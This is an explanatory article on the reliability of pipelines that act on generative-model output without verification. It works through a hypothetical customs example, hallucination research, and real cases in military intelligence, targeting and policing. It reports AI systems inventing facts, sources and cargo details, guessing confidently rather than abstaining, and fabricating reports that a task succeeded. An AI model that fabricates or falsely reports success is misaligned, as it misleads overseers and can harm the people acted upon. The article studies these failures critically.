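# Reliability of automated pipelines that act on generative model output without human verification

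## What an unverified pipeline is and how fabricated output enters it

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after training on very large collections of existing material. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which work with text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting structured records as one of the most common uses of LLMs in working systems, for example to read invoices, fill in medical records and turn documents into database entries. Other software then uses the output, often without anyone checking it first.

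A pipeline is a chain of steps in which each step's output is the next step's input and the last step triggers a decision or an action. A handoff is the point where one step passes its output to the next. A pipeline is unverified when no person or program checks the output passed at its handoffs against the evidence behind it.

In an invented example of how an unverified pipeline can fail, carriers send a customs authority 10,000 cargo manifests a day, each listing what a ship has on board. One model reads each manifest and extracts the cargo into fixed fields. A second combines those fields with other sources, such as port records and earlier voyages, in a short summary. A third reads the summary and assigns a risk level. Ordinary software then puts every high-risk ship on the day's inspection list, and crews go out to inspect those ships.

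| Each day | Number |
|---|---|
| Manifests that enter the pipeline | 10,000 |
| Manifests that describe prohibited cargo | 10 |
| Prohibited cargoes that the pipeline flags | 9 |
| Manifests in which the extraction step invents a detail (1%) | 100 |
| Inventions that would raise a flag (one in ten) | 10 |
| Entries on the list if all ten inventions reach it | 19 |
| False entries among the 19 | 10 |

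The extraction step invents details in only 1 manifest in 100, yet more than half of the entries on the list of flagged manifests are false. Only 1 manifest in 1,000 describes prohibited cargo, and an invention that would raise a flag is just as rare, so true and false entries reach the list in about equal numbers. Halving the rate of invention would still leave five false entries among fourteen, more than a third.

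The calculation assumes that the inventions fall on harmless manifests and that the pipeline raises no false flags for other reasons. It also assumes that the later steps drop none of the ten, though they might drop some. The other 90 inventions do not lead to a crew being sent, but they stay in the authority's records, where a later search may find them.

### Why a model produces content that nothing supports

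A fabrication is content that a generative model presents as fact but that has no basis in its input or in reality. Most of the literature calls it hallucination, though some writers prefer confabulation. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that calling errors hallucinations treats software like a person and passes the errors off as quirks.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of responding "I don't know".

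Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. With enough text, a model learns the patterns of spelling and grammar and gets them right. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model cannot work it out if the date never appeared in the text. It has still learned what dates look like, so it can complete "she was born on" with a plausible date that is wrong. False statements in the training text make the problem worse, but the researchers prove that it occurs even when the text contains no errors.

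The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts as valid whatever it gives more than a certain probability. Its error rate as a writer then has a lower bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_sort is the share of statements the model would sort wrongly in an even mix of valid and false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. Every person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and pretraining tends to make δ small too. The formula then reduces to roughly twice the sorting error, and no sorter can do well on birthdays missing from its training text. In a simplified version of the argument, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly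 once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of the rest to how developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise the expected score only when p was greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

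The guesses also tend to be precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to a student's bluff on a written exam, such as writing "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

Most of these examples concern recall, but the extraction step in the manifest pipeline requires little recall because the manifest is part of its input. The problem arises when the document leaves something out. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance report which states that a motor overheated but gives no cause. The correct entry under "root cause" is "unknown", but a model may instead enter a cooling system failure, a plausible cause that nobody reported.

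Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often this happens. He generated documents from a database so that he knew what they contained, then asked 35 models about people and things that none of the documents mentioned, and about fields missing from particular documents. With up to about 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or a piece of one), the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time and other top models 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model he tested did so more than 10% of the time. Being good at finding facts did little to prevent this. In one configuration, Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but made up an answer to nearly 23% of those that had none. Roig works for a vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested commercial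 tools on a much smaller sample and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers about a supplied set of documents: 6 of 15 from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about one's own files.

Results appear far better when the document contains the answer. Megahed and colleagues had two small models extract the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years from 30 car recall notices, and four reviewers compared the output with the notices. Of their 720 ratings, 710 (98.6%) were the top mark. Roig's rates apply only to questions without an answer, and most fields in most manifests have one, so the 1% in the invented example is a reasonable order of magnitude, though it was not measured.

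### How a fabrication differs from other errors

A classifier, a program that assigns each item one of a fixed set of labels, can pick the wrong label. For example, the risk step in the manifest pipeline may rate a harmless cargo as high-risk even though every fact in the summary is correct. A fabrication changes the facts that the risk step receives. If the extraction step has added 200 drums of a controlled solvent, a high rating is reasonable given that input, and testing the risk step alone will reveal no fault.

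False input is a separate problem. If a shipper lies on the manifest, the extraction step copies the lie faithfully. Comparing the record with the manifest would reveal nothing, and the authority would need outside evidence, perhaps from opening the container. If the extraction step invents a solvent, the same comparison exposes the error immediately, because the manifest does not mention one. Many fabrications are therefore easy to find, provided that someone checks the source.

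Most pipelines automatically check only the form of model output. A schema lists a record's required fields and the type of value each may take, and a validator rejects any record that does not fit. A value of "200 drums" passes whether or not the manifest mentions drums. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models for both valid form and correct values. GPT-5.4, first in their overall ranking, returned valid records about 99% of the time, but only about 80% of its values exactly matched the correct ones. The best exact-match score of any model on ordinary text was 83.0%. Fabrication accounts for only part of the gap, because exact matching also rejects "United States" in place of "American" and a right value in the wrong position in a list. The researchers work for a vendor, JigsawStack.

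In one of their cases, the model added a single word. The source supported "country music artist" and the model returned "American country music artist", which passes every validator. The singer may well be American, in which case the extra word is unsupported but true and, strictly speaking, not a fabrication. A later step that has only the record cannot determine whether the addition is true.

Some pipelines make a model correct the format of its output without making the content more accurate. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes software that extracts data from research papers on solar cells into a database. When the model's output does not fit the required structure, the software sends back the error message and asks again, up to three times. The retry adds no new evidence, and a message that a required number is missing might encourage the model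 to supply one. The builders warn that LLMs sometimes invent "plausible-looking numbers", so they run further automatic checks. Format errors are at least easy to detect. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and Pennington (2026) gave models a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, and none returned a valid record. Software can reject such output immediately.

Human readers also judge output by its form. US commanders did so in 2026, when they nearly sent a boarding party to a Chinese ship because of information a chatbot had invented. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report containing that information as "formatted like any other".

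Handoffs make this worse because they can remove signs of uncertainty. A field called "cargo", for example, may record the model's answer but not that the answer was only probable. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes how systems store intermediate results that rest on weak evidence, feed them into tools or use them to justify later decisions. According to the survey, once a sign of uncertainty is lost between two components, human oversight further along cannot restore it.

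### Four kinds of fabrication

An invented fact is a value, event or cause that the input document does not contain, such as the solvent or the failed cooling system. Comparing the output with the input document will reveal it.

An invented source or record is a document, court case, person or database entry that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and received three different titles, with universities and years. None of the answers had the right title or year. In the manifest pipeline, the merging step might refer to an earlier seizure that no port ever recorded. An invented source or record does more damage than a false fact alone, because it looks like evidence for that fact. It is also fairly easy to catch automatically, because a program can look up a reference. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a pipeline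 that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments. Software first validates the output against a schema, then compares its references with those in the judgment and deletes any that do not appear there. This comparison would not catch a genuine reference attached to the wrong point.

A model that reads a scan, photograph or recording can invent detail that isn't there. It may turn a smudged weight into a clear "8,000 kg", or add a sentence to a noisy stretch of a radio call. Computer vision researchers long used "hallucination" approvingly, for software that adds plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. Invented detail can be found only by checking the original image or recording, but later steps usually receive only the text. Those steps also add errors of their own. Singh and colleagues gave their models ready-made transcripts of meetings, so mishearing played no part, and the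 best model still matched only 23.7% of values.

The last kind is an invented report that a task succeeded. Suppose the merging step has to look up each ship in a port register, the register does not respond, and the summary still reads "register checked, no discrepancies". Nothing in the manifest contradicts this, so only a log of the failed query would reveal the error. Xia and colleagues list tool results, tests and verification records among the things later actions depend on, so an invented report of success can disable the check meant to catch other fabrications.

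### Who stands between the output and the action

The manifest pipeline can run with no person between the software that writes the list and the crews that receive it. If all ten invented entries reach the crews, ten crews will search ships for cargo that was never on any manifest.

The authority might instead ask an officer to approve the list each morning. She has a few minutes for 19 entries and can see the summaries and risk levels but not the manifests. She cannot tell from a summary whether a solvent is real or invented, so she approves all 19, and the same crews go to the same ten ships as under full automation. This is nominal review, which means approval by a person who lacks the time, sources or authority to find an error. It can fail in the same way as full automation, and the officer's signature may lead others to trust the list more than they should.

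An officer who verifies opens the manifest behind each entry and looks for the cargo that the summary names. In ten cases he does not find it, and he strikes the ship off. He can do this only if the pipeline has kept each claim's provenance, the record of which source and step it came from, and handoffs can easily lose that record. The recall study by Megahed and colleagues used a suitable set-up on a small scale. Each screen showed a recall notice beside one generative model's extraction, and reviewers were told to judge by the notice alone. They still disagreed occasionally. When a notice named two makes of lorry but no specific models, the generative model left the field for vehicle models empty. Three reviewers called that incorrect, and the fourth called it mostly correct.

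Megahed and colleagues consider automatic extraction less useful where errors could have serious consequences and nobody has planned a review. Even a planned review can miss problems. The officer who verifies the list checks only what is on it, so he will not find the tenth prohibited cargo, which the pipeline missed, or the 90 fabrications that raised no flag. He would also miss a shipper's lie, because the record matches the manifest.

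## Failures in military intelligence and targeting

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a ship based on a chatbot-generated conclusion about its cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. On the first day of the war, an American strike had hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports have linked AI to that attack too, though the errors known so far are of a different kind.

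### A false report about a Chinese ship

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence, and generated a finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

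Commanders believed the report. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Only two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false". The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued its voyage.

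CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of error the chatbot made. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, which both uranium enrichment plants and many ordinary factories use, calling them weapons components would be a bad inference from a true fact. That is closer to a misclassification than to a hallucination. If the manifest listed nothing of the sort, the chatbot invented the cargo. One source called the error a hallucination, but nobody outside the military can check this without the manifest.

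CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the answer might reveal little about how reliable the chatbot was. It would be more useful to know whether the analyst or the chatbot selected the material. Ynetnews describes a system that drew on signals intelligence in government databases, whereas *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, in The Indian Express, describes the analyst feeding it both the classified and the open material. An analyst who supplied everything already had the material needed to check the answer. If the chatbot fetched the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have seen the passages it relied on, and could have checked them only if the system recorded which ones it used.

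### What the second use of AI removed

The analyst who read the chatbot's answer knew where it came from, but everyone later in the chain received it as a standard intelligence report. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian version of the CNN story, says military officials trust this kind of document.

The formatting step could have copied the chatbot's conclusion exactly and still removed the signs that nobody had verified it, such as the analyst's question and the fact that the answer came from a chatbot. A test comparing the finished report with that answer would then have found no errors. Officials discovered AI's role only when they scrutinised the report, so any mention of it was at least easy to miss. The report is not public, and it may have contained caveats that its readers skipped.

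The mix of sources probably also made the claim more convincing, because a claim that seems to rest on a manifest, public information and intercepts looks as if three sources agree on it. If the chatbot made the connection by itself, none of the three supported it, and a commander could have learned this only by reading the sources.

This was not strictly an automated pipeline, because people carried the output from one step to the next. The analyst could have gone back to the manifest before asking for the formatted report and again before sending it. The commanders were in much the same position as the customs officer who approves a list from summaries alone. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI tools put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to such tools may trust them too readily. Researchers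 call this tendency automation bias and have studied it in experiments.

Officials also told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions. They have no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation relies on it, even as the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for faster and wider use of AI.

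The reason for the late review is unknown. If every boarding requires someone to recheck the underlying intelligence, the procedure worked, though only at the last handoff before the action and with aircraft already in the air. If one officer merely happened to be suspicious, the next false report may reach a less suspicious officer.

### Official responses to the ship report

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official replied to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* without confirming or denying the story. The official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and that it remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

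Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they want the inspectors to have unrestricted access to records of the ship case and the Minab strike, and to look for other serious, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. On the ship case, the senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination" and cited a public report, but the material they released contains no independent evidence.

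Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia mentioned both cases in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his use of chatbots. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. All five legislators belong to the minority party, and their letters are requests that do not themselves open an inquiry.

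Chinese reaction has come mostly from academics. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article includes no official Chinese account of the ship or its cargo, although the cargo's owner could presumably settle the question.

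Outlets in at least half a dozen countries have carried the story, but all of them took it from CNN, so the evidence is still only one newsroom's anonymous sources and an official statement that avoids the subject. The sources' account is detailed and plausible, but some details could be wrong, and retellings already differ on what the analyst and the chatbot each did.

### The strike on the school in Minab

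On 28 February 2026, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, without evidence. National Public Radio has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* dates the preliminary findings to early March and says they identified a Tomahawk missile and "outdated" targeting information.

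Counts of the dead differ somewhat.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| General prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | at least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Letter from 25 US senators, July 2026, citing reports | at least 175 | about 120 |

Only the prosecutor's count has a full breakdown, which DeCamp (2026) reproduces in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. It lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, gives the same figures for pupils and teachers.

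The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the findings are known only from leaks. Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April, and officials have described it as all but complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth have told staff it will not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation is still going on. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would force the report's release.

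The most important leak concerns an analyst's remark in 2019 that a former naval facility now looked like a school, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). The analyst entered the remark in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

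The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, the authoritative target database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The imagery was seven years old, according to the *New York Times*.

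The Minab failure also occurred at a handoff, where a true correction did not get through. In the ship case, the doubts about a false claim were lost when it was passed on. Neither part of the Minab failure required a model, since people wrote the note and people reviewed the site without changing the record.

The senators also cite reports that warnings in the system marked the intelligence on the targets as dated, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If the reports are right, someone knew of the uncertainty before the strike. Preserving signs of uncertainty from one step to the next is a common and sensible recommendation for AI pipelines, but it only helps if a warning can delay the action until someone has dealt with it.

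US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used this process. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the military's main AI targeting programme, said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

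### Whether a model's output played a part in Minab

The known errors in the Minab strike are an outdated record and a correction that was never entered in it. The building had been classified as a naval facility for years, and the senators' account suggests that the classification was once correct. Nobody has publicly shown that fabricated model output played any part in the strike.

According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's investigators found that an "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" contributed to the attack on the school, together with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Published accounts do not explain how the military over-relied on AI. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with the help of Anthropic's language model, Claude. These reports do not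 establish that the school was one of those targets, or that the platform did more than pass on an old entry.

Warner, Reed and Coons referred to an AI targeting platform "relying on outdated geospatial data", which would fit that last possibility. A model that takes "naval facility" from a database and recommends the site as a naval target has accurately copied a false input, just as the extraction step copies a shipper's lie. The reviewers needed newer evidence from outside the database. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

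AI could also do harm by suggesting more targets than people can check. Assuming an hour per review, checking a day's output of 1,000 suggestions would take 125 people a full eight-hour shift. Planners had weeks to prepare at least part of the list. But according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Decoder, more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days, and mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. Under such pressure, a wrong entry could stay on the list even if every model worked as intended.

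Some political statements come close to conflating the two American cases. Raskin and Garcia wrote that Americans have a right to know if the military killed schoolchildren on the faulty advice of a chatbot. The present evidence does not establish that it did.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports on Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli systems used in the Gaza war, are much more precise about how long review took. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham describes the Gospel as recommending buildings and other structures as targets.

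As described, both systems score or recommend rather than write accounts of events, so their typical error is a misclassification. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, or relatives of militants, because their patterns of communication resembled those of known members. Every call in such a person's record may be real, but the classification can still be wrong. A reviewer therefore cannot find the error by looking for invented details and has to judge whether the pattern indicates membership.

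Checking a target takes time, and according to the officers there was very little. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that the main check was whether the person was male, since the armed groups were not thought to have women in their ranks. Such a check misses every man flagged by mistake. The officer said that he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval, so if his account is accurate, the review was nominal. Twenty seconds would also have been too short to catch a fabrication, because a reviewer would first have to find and open the sources.

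Abraham also reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90% correct. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those people did not belong to either group. The military has not published the sample or the criteria its staff used, so outsiders cannot test the 90% figure.

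The Israeli military rejects this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. The military has presented the Gospel as a tool that gives a recommendation to a human analyst, who makes their own identification.

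The two sides disagree about what Lavender is for, but their accounts of review could both be true, because a directive can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. Records of how long analysts took and which sources they opened would help settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

### From single cases to a rate

The ship case shows that a chatbot's false conclusion can nearly lead to a military operation in a few steps, even with people involved at every step. The frequency of such errors can't be calculated from public figures, because neither the number of intelligence reports that analysts prepared with AI nor the number of those that contained fabrications is public. One source told CNN that the hallucination behind the ship report was not an isolated case, but gave no count.

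Nobody can estimate the rate from the known cases either. The ship made the news because officials caught the error at a dramatic moment and several people then talked to reporters. A false report that led to nothing would probably have stayed secret, and one that nobody checked would still count as accurate. News coverage also leaves out the correct AI-assisted reports, which may number in the thousands. The published cases could therefore make the problem look rarer or more common than it is.

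Lavender's 10% is the only error rate in these accounts, and it concerns a scoring system, so it does not measure how often a chatbot fabricates a ship's cargo. The staff reportedly obtained it by checking a random sample of outputs by hand, including those that had caused no trouble, and the same method would work for chatbots. Inspectors general could use it on intelligence reports if agencies recorded which ones analysts had written with AI. In the ship case, officials seem to have learned that AI was used only after the aircraft had taken off.

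## Failures in policing, surveillance and public administration

In October 2025, an advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa. A police report defending the ban referred to an earlier Maccabi match in London that never took place. The police had got this reference from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. The police inspectorate and a committee of MPs have investigated the case, so much more is public about it than about the Chinese ship report.

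### How the police came to recommend a ban

Birmingham City Council was responsible for the safety certificate for the match on 6 November 2025. A Safety Advisory Group, whose meetings included police officers, councillors and other local bodies, advised the council on conditions. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the main reason for the ban was the advice of West Midlands Police.

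The police had real grounds for concern. They had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call in some communities for people to "arm themselves", and they wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. They still planned at first to let Maccabi fans attend, but changed their minds after a video meeting on 1 October with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Dutch accounts of that match broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused disorder and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence.

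Officers briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. In a letter giving his preliminary views, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found no material inaccuracy in the main briefing. On 9 October, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale because the proposal to exclude the fans had been challenged. The police commander in overall charge replied on 10 October with a letter that contained several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, after another oral briefing that omitted those statements, the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets.

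The decision drew heavy criticism, including from the prime minister, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October. The chair asked the police for a written report with information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Their report included the match that never happened, and the ban stayed in place.

### The match against West Ham

According to the report, Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs at a hearing on 1 December 2025 that the two clubs have never met. He said West Ham beat the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on the date given in the report. UK Parliament has published a transcript of the hearing.

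The search that produced the error seems to have begun with a gap in the police's own records. Football officers share a system that holds intelligence on previous matches. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs at a second hearing, also published by UK Parliament, that the system held nothing on Maccabi's visits to the UK. The club had played in the UK without any recorded incidents, which was useful information for a risk assessment. A member of the force still searched online for the last match and found a fixture with an opponent and an exact date. Roig's tests of questions about missing information produced the same kind of error.

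One of Cooke's interviewees called the match "an AI hallucination", and the Home Affairs Committee also concluded that AI had generated false information. Neither inquiry has published the question put to Copilot or its answer. Copilot may have invented the match, mixed up two fixtures on a web page, or copied someone else's mistake, in which case the error was already in its input. In every case, a quick check of West Ham's results for November 2023 would have exposed the error.

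### How much weight the false match carried

Neither inquiry reports that the West Ham match appeared in anything the advisory group received before the police submitted their written report on 23 October, a week after the group decided on the ban. The match therefore cannot explain the original decision, although it was in the report that the group used to reconsider. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said the 24 October briefing had "underpinned" the decision, but on Cooke's dates the briefing can only have helped to keep the ban in place.

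The false match may still have influenced the police. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara seemed to tell MPs that officers had heard about the online research at their first planning meeting, when they still expected to admit Maccabi fans. Cooke also thought the commanders would already have had the later report's inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. But if O'Hara is right, officers believed in the match for some time without wanting to exclude anyone. The claim gave only a date and an opponent, with no mention of violence. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that it had "no material impact" on the report, which is probably fair for this one claim.

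The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the information in the 10 October letter came from an AI search, so it reached the advisory group six days before the group decided on the ban. The letter said that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The later report blamed Maccabi fans for throwing members of the public into the river. But Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors about one person who ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

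The committee does not identify which of the claims came from Copilot. Guildford told MPs that the Dutch commanders had described people being thrown into the river. Nobody recorded the meeting with them, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so outsiders cannot tell whether a claim came from the Dutch commanders, a misunderstanding by the officer, or Copilot.

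Other errors have a human explanation. The report said 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Guildford called this a "professional assumption" by one of his commanders about the number needed over several days. The Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The report also said 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities. Mann thought someone had reached a figure of this size by adding about 400 Israeli fans in a casino to a group of 50 to 70 involved in an altercation with taxi drivers. He said a crowd had been waiting outside the casino to ambush the 400.

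Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. All except the West Ham match overstated the disorder in Amsterdam or Maccabi fans' part in it. The report turned one officer with hearing loss into "several" injured officers, and a single reported assault on a taxi driver into "serious assaults". Careless errors would be more likely to include understatements as well. The pattern fits Cooke's finding that the police showed confirmation bias, giving more weight to information that supported their expectations. The committee agreed with him and added that the police had selected evidence partly to justify the ban.

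The police would almost certainly have made the same recommendation without the West Ham match. Without any of Copilot's claims, their case would have been weaker, but they would still have had the local threats and the Dutch commanders' remark that they never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirm the remark but say it referred to the clashes between both sides, not only to the behaviour of Maccabi fans. A force less convinced of its conclusion might have checked Copilot's claims before using them.

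### Who could have caught the errors

The person who ran the search could have checked its output more easily than anyone else, using a list of old football results. The IOPC is investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has also notified Guildford and three serving officers that it is investigating their conduct. These are allegations, and the IOPC says the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

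The police had another opportunity to check the report. If Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have dealt with the crowd, and one phone call could have established how the fans behaved. Asked why nobody had called, Guildford said he believed it was because that piece of information was irrelevant. The police also missed evidence from real matches. Mann had attended a match between Maccabi and Chelsea with 3,000 Maccabi fans present, and Maccabi had also played at Stoke City, but the police did not ask the forces in either place about those matches.

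West Midlands Police also had an internal check that they did not fully use. The intelligence commander appointed for the match took no part in preparing the report, and some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. The force's most senior officers approved the report. They had the authority to demand its sources, so their approval could have been more than nominal review, but it did not stop the false match.

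The advisory group was in a weaker position because its members depended on the police for intelligence, much as the customs officer who sees only the summaries depends on the pipeline. They could have read the official Dutch accounts of the events in Amsterdam, which were public, and the committee criticised them for not challenging the police enough. But it also concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive in politically sensitive cases.

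Two outside checks also failed. The national football policing unit reviewed the police's decision-making and, according to Guildford, supported it. That review is dated 21 October, two days before the written report's date. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence.

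More people relied on the written report after the group had received it. An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. The police also repeated the claim about 500 to 600 fans in a letter to the committee on 21 November. By then, the claim appeared to have several police sources, although they all went back to the same material.

### How the police explained the error

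At the hearing on 1 December, Guildford accepted that the West Ham match was fictitious and said it came from "social media scraping". When an MP asked directly whether the force had done an AI search, Guildford denied it. The press soon reported the accusation, including The Jewish Chronicle in *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*.

On 6 January 2026, Guildford told the MPs, "We do not use AI". He now said that one officer had found the match through a Google search after finding nothing in the football system. O'Hara also said that nobody had used AI. Six days later, Guildford corrected the record in a letter to the committee. He wrote that the error "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot" and offered a "profound apology" (The Guardian, 2026). The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports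 that he retired later that week.

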